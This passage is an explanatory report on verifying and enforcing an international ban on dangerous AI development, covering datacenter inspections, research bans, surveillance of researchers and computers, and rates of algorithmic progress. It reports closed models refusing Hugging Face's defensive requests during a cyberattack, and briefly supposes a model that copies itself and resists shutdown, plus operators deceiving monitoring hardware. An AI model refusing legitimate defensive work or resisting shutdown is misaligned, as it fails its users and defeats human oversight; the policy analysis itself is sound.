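Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the codes. But Nvidia did not design its version to resist advanced physical attacks, and here the attacker could be a state with the chip in its own building. The alternative is to install new devices in the network equipment to record all traffic between machines. These devices could use older, simpler chips that both countries could inspect or make together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build this hardware within months, but do not know how much it would cost or how long it would take to install everywhere.

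Daley asks that any such system meet a stricter test, which he calls filterability. The inspected country should be able to confirm for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it is an open question whether those methods would work against a hostile state. An agreement made in the next few years would therefore have to tolerate some leaks, and governments would sign it only if they feared uncontrolled AI development more than the loss of some secrets.

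### What past treaties suggest about inspectors

Arms control treaties give some idea of who should do the inspecting. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database contains 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015.

Treaties between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties. These inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as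 often. All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national surveillance come from two-country treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment.

The analysis is a blog post from a two-day research event in April 2026, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study. It also counts what treaties provided for, not how much cheating different inspectors caught. The pattern still makes practical sense, because two governments can inspect each other, but a hundred members would need thousands of separate arrangements to do the same.

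The draft treaty combines both models. It begins with American and Chinese inspectors but invites every country to join, and it copies the two-country treaties' ban on interfering with satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that protecting national surveillance in this way would be new for a treaty with many members. They propose continuous remote monitoring as the main check, with visits when something looks unusual.

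They also want unusual computing data to trigger surprise inspections automatically, because states have historically avoided demanding one when the suspect had a powerful protector. The draft treaty has a similar weakness, since a surprise inspection requires the consent of every member of the Executive Council. China could block one in China, and the United States could block one at home. An approved inspection might also come too late. The suspected country has 24 hours to open the site after the council's decision, but 10,000 chips can complete a banned run in about three days, so someone would have to notice the run, report it and win the vote within the first two days. Stopping a run at a large site requires constant monitoring, so surprise inspections are better suited to finding hidden chips.

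An AI inspectorate would be harder to staff than those of earlier treaties. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Chemical weapons inspectors have used largely the same procedures since 1997, but AI abilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its procedures.

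### When would rivals accept monitoring?

Daley considers a milder agreement than MIRI's, in which the United States and China would announce their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without banning any. He thinks this is plausible if both countries expect AI development to continue and neither believes a short lead would bring lasting dominance. Advance notice would then spare each from launching a costly emergency programme in response to a surprise. But if a government thought getting ahead would give it a permanent advantage, it would have a strong reason to hide its progress.

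MIRI's treaty depends on a different belief, that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, including its builders. A government that accepted this would see nothing to gain from secretly winning the race to build it, but one that thought it could control a superintelligence might sign the treaty and cheat, or refuse to sign. Better inspection technology would make cheating riskier without changing what either government believed about superintelligence.

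Even governments that want an agreement must decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The inspections were meant to check for underground tests, which instruments at the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement would similarly have to decide how large a hidden training run they could tolerate, and opponents could always object that a smaller one might escape detection.

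## When would a regime have to watch people?

Inspectors in a datacenter can stop a large training run, but they cannot stop someone from discovering how to train the same model with a hundredth of the chips. After such a discovery, limits on chips would no longer protect anyone, and officials would have to monitor the people who make discoveries or own computers. This monitoring is the fifth level of a nonproliferation regime. The narrowest version covers a few thousand AI researchers, a wider one covers anyone who buys or uses an ordinary computer, and the widest covers everyone at all times.

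### Watching researchers

A model's abilities depend on its training compute and on the quality of its training methods, so a treaty that limits only compute leaves the methods free to improve. Scher and colleagues see three ways in which this could undermine their draft treaty. First, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Second, a single invention can cut the requirement by more than that at once. By one estimate, the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress. Third, an approach quite unlike today's might need far less compute from the start. Officials could anticipate the steady trend and lower their limits, but a sudden invention might give them no warning.

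The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model outside monitored datacenters, for example across many scattered sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal. A research office within the treaty's technical body would divide the restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, publish or teach. The office could move the boundary as the field changed.

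That boundary would be hard to draw. A team that learned to train a cancer-detection model on a tenth of the usual scans would have done medical research, but the same method might work on a language model. The team might not know it had crossed that boundary until it had made the discovery. The draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries.

To check that researchers obey the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on neighbouring ones. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. Datacenter inspections would help too. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar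 method in a declared run would suggest that someone had done banned research.

The draft also relies on whistleblowers, because satellites cannot show what a research team is doing inside a military base. It would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues also considered paying them, but some governments might regard that as bribing citizens to betray their country. Whistleblowing is less invasive than interviews, since nobody has to watch people who have nothing to report. It works best against large projects, where at least one member is likely to have doubts, and much less well against three friends who trust one another.

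The number of people a regime would have to supervise depends on how many could make a dangerous discovery. Scher and colleagues based their figure of 5,000 technical staff on the contributors credited on six leading models. They counted 2,708 people and nearly doubled that total to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. They think only a few hundred of the 5,000 are critical. In 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive training run.

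These estimates count people who are good at building models with present methods. They are a reasonable guide if the aim is to stop the leading laboratories from continuing in secret, but a much weaker guide to who might invent a new approach. The drafters admit that a few researchers with commonly available hardware could do that. Nobody can manufacture advanced chips alone, however. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, and the drafters suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring the individuals.

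The strongest objection to such a regime is that it restricts freedom of inquiry. A ban on publishing and teaching punishes people for spreading ideas before anyone has used them to do harm, and it prevents discoveries whose benefits nobody can foresee. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the ban narrow, though they expect it to be fairly broad within AI.

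American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. It is unsettled whether this "born secret" doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court might have decided the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A similar rule for AI would also face a practical problem, because private companies and universities around the world already have much of the relevant knowledge.

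Governments can also influence researchers with less force. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists themselves agreed not to carry out some dangerous DNA experiments. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. An AI research ban would put many well-paid specialists out of work, so offering them other jobs might prevent more violations than interviewing them. Neither precedent shows that a general ban would hold. AI researchers would have to give up the main aim of their field, whereas the biologists gave up a short list of experiments and continued the rest of their work.

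### Watching ordinary computers

Without a research ban, the threefold yearly trend gives a rough date for when home computers would begin to matter. At the speed the drafters assume, one H100 performs about 3.15 × 10²² operations in a year, and it has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. A home computer would therefore need about 100 to 320 years to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty's ban begins. The time until it could train an equally capable model in a single year is:

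waiting time in years = log(years of computing needed today) ÷ log(3)

This gives about four to five years, or about eight to nine for a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The wait could be longer because home computers have too little memory to train large models easily, but better home computers would shorten it. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues, which is uncertain. Scher and colleagues regard research limits as a necessary part of chip limits because, if the trend continued, ordinary computers would "eventually become dangerous" and monitoring datacenters would no longer be enough.

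Regulators might have to worry about home computers much sooner if someone released a dangerous model small enough to run on them. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model already runs on an ordinary computer. If a model of that size could help its user make a biological weapon, regulators would have to act before home computers could train one.

Yet there are few proposals for controlling consumer hardware. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers effectively and say it would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Their treaty asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales larger than one H100-equivalent. They considered registering every such chip but decided against it because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once officials have found the large clusters. Their research office might also restrict work on consumer hardware that could train AI efficiently,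 which would limit what manufacturers can design without requiring anyone to watch buyers.

A group could still combine many small machines. It would take between 48 and 160 home computers to match the capacity of 16 H100s, and their owners could be in different countries. The draft's ban on research into training across scattered machines is partly meant to keep this impractical.

If training dangerous AI on personal computers became practical, a government could limit the speed of the chips that shops sell, require buyers to register, as some states once did with typewriters and printing presses, or make every computer report what it was running. A speed limit would not invade anyone's privacy, but it would not affect the machines people already own. A register would show who owned a fast computer, but not what they used it for. Reporting software could show this, but it would expose people's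 private work, and a skilled owner could remove it or disconnect the computer. The people most worth watching would be the most likely to escape monitoring, so everyone else would lose their privacy for little gain.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for watching everyone concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a drawn ball back.

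The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

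- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

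Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government that closed every physics department would have left thousands of clever people wondering what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. Confiscating all glass and batteries would have been nearly impossible. Eventually people would have begun to destroy cities, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

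A weapon that is harder to make than this could still threaten civilisation if it were destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

For threats of this kind, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously sent encrypted video and sound to the cloud. Software would classify what the wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to an official, who could speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People could take off the tag only in places that already had enough sensors. The software would blur intimate body parts, and it could hide faces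 until investigators needed them.

Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not claim that anyone could supply the system at that price today. He suggests that it might even save money by preventing ordinary crime, but that would depend heavily on its accuracy. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, officials would have to deal with 800,000 false alarms.

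The tag would suit some AI dangers better than others. It could film what people type and what appears on their screens, so the authorities would not have to break any encryption. But the software would have to recognise a forbidden training program from a few lines of code on a screen. The computer could also go on training for months after its owner left the room.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

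"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" makes a conditional claim about surveillance, though people often describe it as a proposal to put a camera on everyone. Its opening summary says that civilisation "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general ability to cope with black balls that empower individuals. Bostrom treats the existence of black balls as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there are none. He chose the name "freedom tag" to sound Orwellian, as a reminder of how people could misuse the system.

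He concludes that the hypothesis provides a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason becomes stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He says almost nothing about the opposing arguments, because he considers them well known, and "offers no judgment about the overall balance". But he thinks many earlier debates overlooked this reason, and that taking it into account should make people more favourable to such measures. He suggests it might be prudent to start with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and stricter customer checks by companies that sell biotech supplies, though he warns that these cover only some of the possible dangers.

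The paper also gives a reason to doubt that universal surveillance would solve the main problem with AI. Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligence among the cases where a few powerful actors have incentives to take terrible risks, because each fears that a less careful rival will build it first. A government that watched all its citizens could still enter that race. His main remedy for such cases is global governance, and he thinks stronger policing at home might make conflict between states more likely.

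### Replies to the argument

Bostrom's argument requires only a very small fraction of a very large population to want to destroy civilisation. He anticipated the objection, which many readers raise, that hardly anyone does. He adds that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. If a single attacker were enough to destroy civilisation, it would hardly matter whether there were a thousand or five hundred.

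Critics in online discussions have made a better version of this reply, which is that people who want mass destruction are rarely able to cause it. Terrorists with a political goal may be open to negotiation. Cults that want to end the world for its own sake are fewer, and probably worse at recruiting competent members. No such group has yet caused a global catastrophe, which suggests that doing so is harder than it looks or that existing precautions work. Bostrom partly anticipated this as well. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he accepts that screening laboratory staff could help while a technology still requires rare skills. The disagreement is therefore about how long those skills will remain necessary. If AI systems come to supply the expertise, past failures will be a poor guide to future risk.

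Other replies concern the watchers, who could use the system to seize or keep power. Bostrom acknowledges this danger at some length. Online critics add that people who want to cause destruction would try to get jobs in the surveillance service, and that a society that trusted the system might stop preparing for disasters.

Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could also create more attackers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He claims that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If so, a government that introduced oppressive surveillance to catch such people would produce more of them. Ćirković has found a gap in the original paper,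 which says little about why anyone joins the residual. But a novel is weak evidence about how common the effect is, and apocalyptic groups can also form in democracies, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Japan.

Ćirković also proposes that researchers map future technologies in advance, so that governments can identify the black balls and prevent their development. He regards this as an addition to the original proposals, though Bostrom had already recommended something similar, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom rejects a halt to all invention because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Mapping seems more promising for physical technologies than for AI. An engineer can tell that a cheaper way of enriching uranium would help bomb-makers, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after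 they have trained it.

Protective technology could make some surveillance unnecessary. Better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks, for instance, would make an engineered germ less deadly no matter who released it. Bostrom supports such work but does not think it is enough when attack stays easier than defence. Scher and colleagues argue that AI may learn to attack critical computer systems before engineers finish securing them, even if engineers can eventually secure all of them.

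The proposed research ban is meant to slow a dangerous technology. It would put several thousand people under supervision now to keep the computing power needed for a dangerous model from falling to what a home computer can supply. If it fell that far, governments would have to either rely on defences that may not exist or monitor a much larger part of the public.

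## Which threats require which level of control?

A government would have reason to monitor home computers only if someone could train or run a dangerous model on one. Every other level of control also depends on assumptions about the threat, and people who disagree about how invasive a nonproliferation regime should be often disagree about those assumptions.

### Six facts about the threat

Nobody knows the smallest number of chips that can train a dangerous model, but that number determines how many owners officials have to monitor. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and only large companies and states have that many. If 16 chips were enough, a well-funded university laboratory could do it.

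Running a dangerous model usually takes much less hardware than training one. Barnett puts the weights of the best open-weight models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave a set of that size unmonitored. A smaller dangerous model might run on a home computer, as the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models already does.

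Outsiders can run a model on their own hardware only if they can get its weights, so publishing the weights extends the problem from one developer to everyone who owns suitable hardware. The number of people able to do harm therefore depends on the hardware needed to train a model, the hardware needed to run it, and who has the weights. The evidence on how many of these people are willing to do harm is poor.

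The two remaining facts are how much damage one failure could cause and how much defences could limit it. A regime can tolerate an occasional failure if the result is an expensive cyberattack, but not if it is a plague that kills billions. Defences such as software patches, vaccines and air filters can reduce a catastrophe to a smaller disaster, and the better they are, the less a regime has to prevent.

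### What share of attempts would a regime have to stop?

A simple formula connects the number of actors to the job that officials face:

expected successes per year = able actors × yearly chance that each one tries × (1 − share of attempts stopped)

Suppose a government will accept one success every ten years on average, or 0.1 a year. If 20 companies could train a dangerous model and each has a 5% chance of trying in any year, there will be one attempt a year, and officials have to stop 90% of attempts. If a million people could do it and one in 100,000 tries each year, there will be ten attempts a year, and officials have to stop 99%. The last column of the table uses a stricter target of one success in a thousand years.

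| Who is able | Yearly chance that each one tries | Attempts a year | Share to stop for 0.1 successes a year | Share to stop for 0.001 successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 companies | 5% | 1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 million people | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how likely a company is to train a dangerous model against the rules, or how many people would use one to kill. But the table shows why the number of capable actors matters so much. Each person in the last row is no more dangerous than one of the million people above them, and is 5,000 times less likely to try than one of the companies. But because there are 100 million of them, officials would still have to stop all but one attempt in 10,000.

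The right target depends on whether a single success would be catastrophic. At 0.1 successes a year, the chance of at least one within a decade is about 63%. A government might accept that risk for a cyberattack that shuts down a port, but is unlikely to accept it for an engineered pandemic. Officials would struggle to meet the stricter target even with 20 companies, because they could miss only one attempt in a thousand.

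The formula treats the actors as independent, although a single leaked training method could enable thousands of them at once. It also treats their willingness as fixed, but the threat of punishment may discourage some people and oppressive surveillance may radicalise others, as Ćirković argues. The formula assumes that every attempt succeeds unless officials stop it, which exaggerates the danger from people who lack the skill to carry out their plans. It counts only successful attempts, so it doesn't measure how many innocent people officials would investigate.

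A more serious omission is that one successful violation can change the other numbers. If one of the 20 companies trains a dangerous model and publishes the weights, the situation immediately shifts from the first row of the table to the second or third. Even if the violation does no direct harm, officials who previously needed to stop only 90% of attempts would now have to stop 99% or more, including attempts by people they have never heard of.

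### How long will chips remain a bottleneck?

Even without a leak, more actors will become able to train a dangerous model, because training methods keep improving. Suppose that such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so training the model would take 500 times their yearly output. The time until a year of their output is enough is log(500) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain), the same formula as for home computers. That is 5.7 years if the compute required falls threefold each year, and 1.5 years if it falls sixtyfold. The training run itself would then take another year. The starting figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is also an illustration. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training xAI's Grok 4 had already taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

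The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on a common scale, estimates about six times a year, but its method gives anything from no progress to fiftyfold under other assumptions.

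The sixtyfold rate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, the analysis identifies the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The weighted average of these rates is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×. The paper also gives a personal estimate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

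The lines for individual scores showed progress of between about 2× and about 30,000× a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models may score well partly because their developers tuned them to the tests. But the critic also thought 3× was too low for this kind of progress, and predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall about thirteenfold within a year.

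Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. It also explains why all the estimates are weak. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, especially for post-training, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which leaves little data for measuring a long trend. Many estimates also wrongly assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

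Small samples can give misleading estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. This comparison implies that efficiency improves well over a hundredfold a year, but the estimate for GPT-5's compute is speculative, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap.

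| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Years until 16 H100s could do the job in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 9.0 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.5 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 |
| 20× | MIRI Technical Governance Team's expectation | 2.1 |
| 60× | MIRI Technical Governance Team's weighted average | 1.5 |

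The fastest rates may overstate the danger from small clusters, partly because they measure how quickly others match a result that somebody has already achieved. Followers know that the goal is possible, and they can train their models on the leader's answers. If a treaty had kept anyone from training the first dangerous model, there would be no leader to copy, so the sixtyfold rate is more relevant after a dangerous model exists than before.

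The other reason is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Most of the difference came from the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced grew with the size of the run. If this is right, a small cluster gets only part of the benefit a large company gets from the same invention.

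However, the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty calls small, can perform 200,000 times that in a year. According to Epoch AI, extrapolating the results to 10²³ FLOP implies a gain of about 2.2× a year, which would put the closing date nearly eight years away. The extrapolation is weak support for relaxing the limits because it spans five orders of magnitude and leaves out better training data and most of post-training.

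Cheaper hardware also adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold each year. The draft treaty sets its cut-off in H100-equivalents, so better chips would not let anyone legally exceed it. But at that rate a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $110,000 after 5.7 years, and many more people could afford one.

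A regime built on chips therefore has between one and a half and nine years before it has to cover much smaller clusters, unless it also slows research. The lower part of that range is a problem for the draft treaty, whose staged plan gives officials two years to find the smallest clusters that owners must declare. At 20× a year, clusters just below that size would become dangerous around the end of those two years.

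### What could governments not undo?

Efficiency gains are one of 15 "pathways" by which Barnett thinks governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the draft treaty. He asks whether governments that later wanted such a treaty could still enforce it. He sorts the pathways into four groups and rates each one as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

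The first group concerns hardware. Governments might lose track of chips already in use, either through smuggling or because states that expect a ban stockpile them. They might also lose track of new chips if production spread beyond today's few factories. Barnett considers both difficult to reverse, though he thinks new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. In the third pathway, owners learn to deceive the monitoring equipment. Barnett calls this reversible because, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, though they would lose the economic benefits of their existing models.

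The second group concerns compute thresholds. Barnett rates two of these threats as difficult to reverse. Developers might learn to train across many small clusters, which he suggests countering by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces. Restrictions on research might also fail, for instance if scientists moved to countries that refuse to cooperate. He considers continued efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse, along with new methods that need far less training, including methods that make a model more capable by letting it run for longer.

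All three pathways in the third group, dangerous models, are almost impossible to reverse: a developer trains a dangerous model, someone releases or steals its weights, or the model begins to operate on its own. In the last group, which is political, society's dependence on AI and a more divided world would be difficult to reverse, but Barnett thinks governments could still overcome the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to allow inspections, and a lack of credible penalties.

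The five pathways that Barnett considers almost irreversible all involve information. Nobody can take back a published method or copied weights, but chips wear out and governments change their minds. This suggests that officials with limited political support should prioritize preventing dangerous weights and methods from spreading, and can be more patient with problems such as lobbying.

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Barnett rates lost hardware as difficult to reverse, but elsewhere writes that its widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. He also admits there is no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. His paper is more useful for showing how the failures lead to one another. He says eight of the other pathways can directly cause someone to develop a dangerous model, which can then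 lead to its release.

### Why a dangerous model changes what officials have to watch

A regime that only has to limit training stays fairly mild, because most companies and people use AI but never train a large model. Once someone creates a dangerous model, limiting training is no longer enough, even if the developer never releases it. Other governments would want proof that nobody was running the model, so inspectors would have to monitor inference as well.

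Deleting the model would not solve the problem. During training, a developer spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even if it deleted them all, it might be unable to prove this to a rival state, and an employee might have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

If a model's weights become public, officials must find clusters as small as a dozen or so chips, rather than only those with thousands. Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden uses, such as designing a weapon, from ordinary questions. Alternatively, officials could allow chips to run only approved models. Unlike a limit on large training runs, either rule would affect hospitals, universities and small businesses that run their own models.

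A dangerous model that could obtain computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown would be even harder to contain. There would be no owner to fine or arrest. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and a shutdown of the global internet. He warns that even these measures might fail, partly because some datacenters have shielding.

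How soon a dangerous model might become public depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, up from its earlier figure of three. The difference in ability was about that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

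The true lag is probably longer. Raschka notes that closed developers may have had equally good models in private before they released them. Public tests may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A furniture-assembly test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months.

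Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months because Chinese laboratories have lost access to rented chips abroad and find it harder to copy American models through distillation. These laboratories make most of the leading open-weight models, so if this is right, customer checks on cloud computing may already be slowing the spread of new abilities. It is too early to tell, because the American rule took effect only in November and companies also delay releases for commercial reasons.

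If a leading company trained a dangerous model tomorrow, the public might have an open-weight equivalent in three to nine months. A government that restrained only its own companies would gain little more time than that. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

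### Should governments aim for resilience instead?

If the lag is so short, prevention may be the wrong aim. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They want governments to invest in resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly.

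Part of their argument is that nonproliferation cannot last. Knowledge of how to train models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep the number of developers small. They also think prevention makes society more fragile, because everyone comes to depend on a few companies whose systems could all fail in the same way. They point out that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, but an email provider can check the sender and the links.

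Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2025) make a milder claim in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They agree that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it, and argue that society should therefore also learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. They propose this in addition to controls on AI, and it is compatible with most of the regimes described so far.

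Under the formula, resilience reduces the share of attempts that officials must stop. If defences keep nine out of ten successful attempts from becoming catastrophes, that share falls from 99% to 90% for a million people, and from 99.99% to 99.9% for 100 million. For the 20 companies it falls from 90% to zero, so good defences would make the controls unnecessary, at least for a government that accepts one catastrophe every ten years.

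Controls can also weaken defenders. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, Hugging Face tried to use closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack, but their built-in safety rules blocked its requests. The company instead used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. This is a single case, and a closed developer could solve the problem by giving verified defenders wider access. But if a regime had removed every capable open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had to wait for that access during the attack.

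Resilience works best where defenders can act quickly and a failure is survivable. An email provider can update its filters within hours, and a bank can refund a stolen payment. Cities cannot replace the ventilation in every building within the three to nine months before an open-weight model catches up, and deaths in an epidemic are irreversible. Making a biological weapon still involves practical obstacles that writing malware does not, which gives defenders some extra time, but nobody knows how many of those obstacles a better model would remove.

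The disagreement is deepest over superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive most of the other dangers they list, including misuse and war. They base their case for a ban on AI systems that could permanently take power from humans, because such systems could also overcome any defences people had prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to support the higher levels of control, but defences such as air filters and software patches will not reassure someone who shares MIRI's view.

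The objection that nonproliferation cannot last is persuasive for models that millions of people could train or run. It is much weaker while only about 20 companies could train a dangerous model, since officials can identify all of them. Even a temporary regime could give defenders time to prepare. Governments that want both prevention and better defences have to start with prevention, because they can improve defences after a release but cannot recall the weights. That supports checks before release, but it does not justify monitoring people to stop harms that cheaper defences could contain.

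### The lowest level that could be enough

The table matches each assumption about the threat with the mildest level of control that could plausibly deal with it. These matches are judgements based on what each level can detect, and they assume officials carry out the checks competently. Each level relies on records from the levels below it. In the first row, no controls are necessary. In the last three, no level is reliable, so a government that believed one of those assumptions would have to depend on defences, diplomacy or preventing the situation from arising.

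| Assumption about the threat | Lowest level that could be enough | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No model that anyone could soon build would cause a catastrophe, or defences would contain the harm | None | Ordinary law and better defences can deal with the damage |
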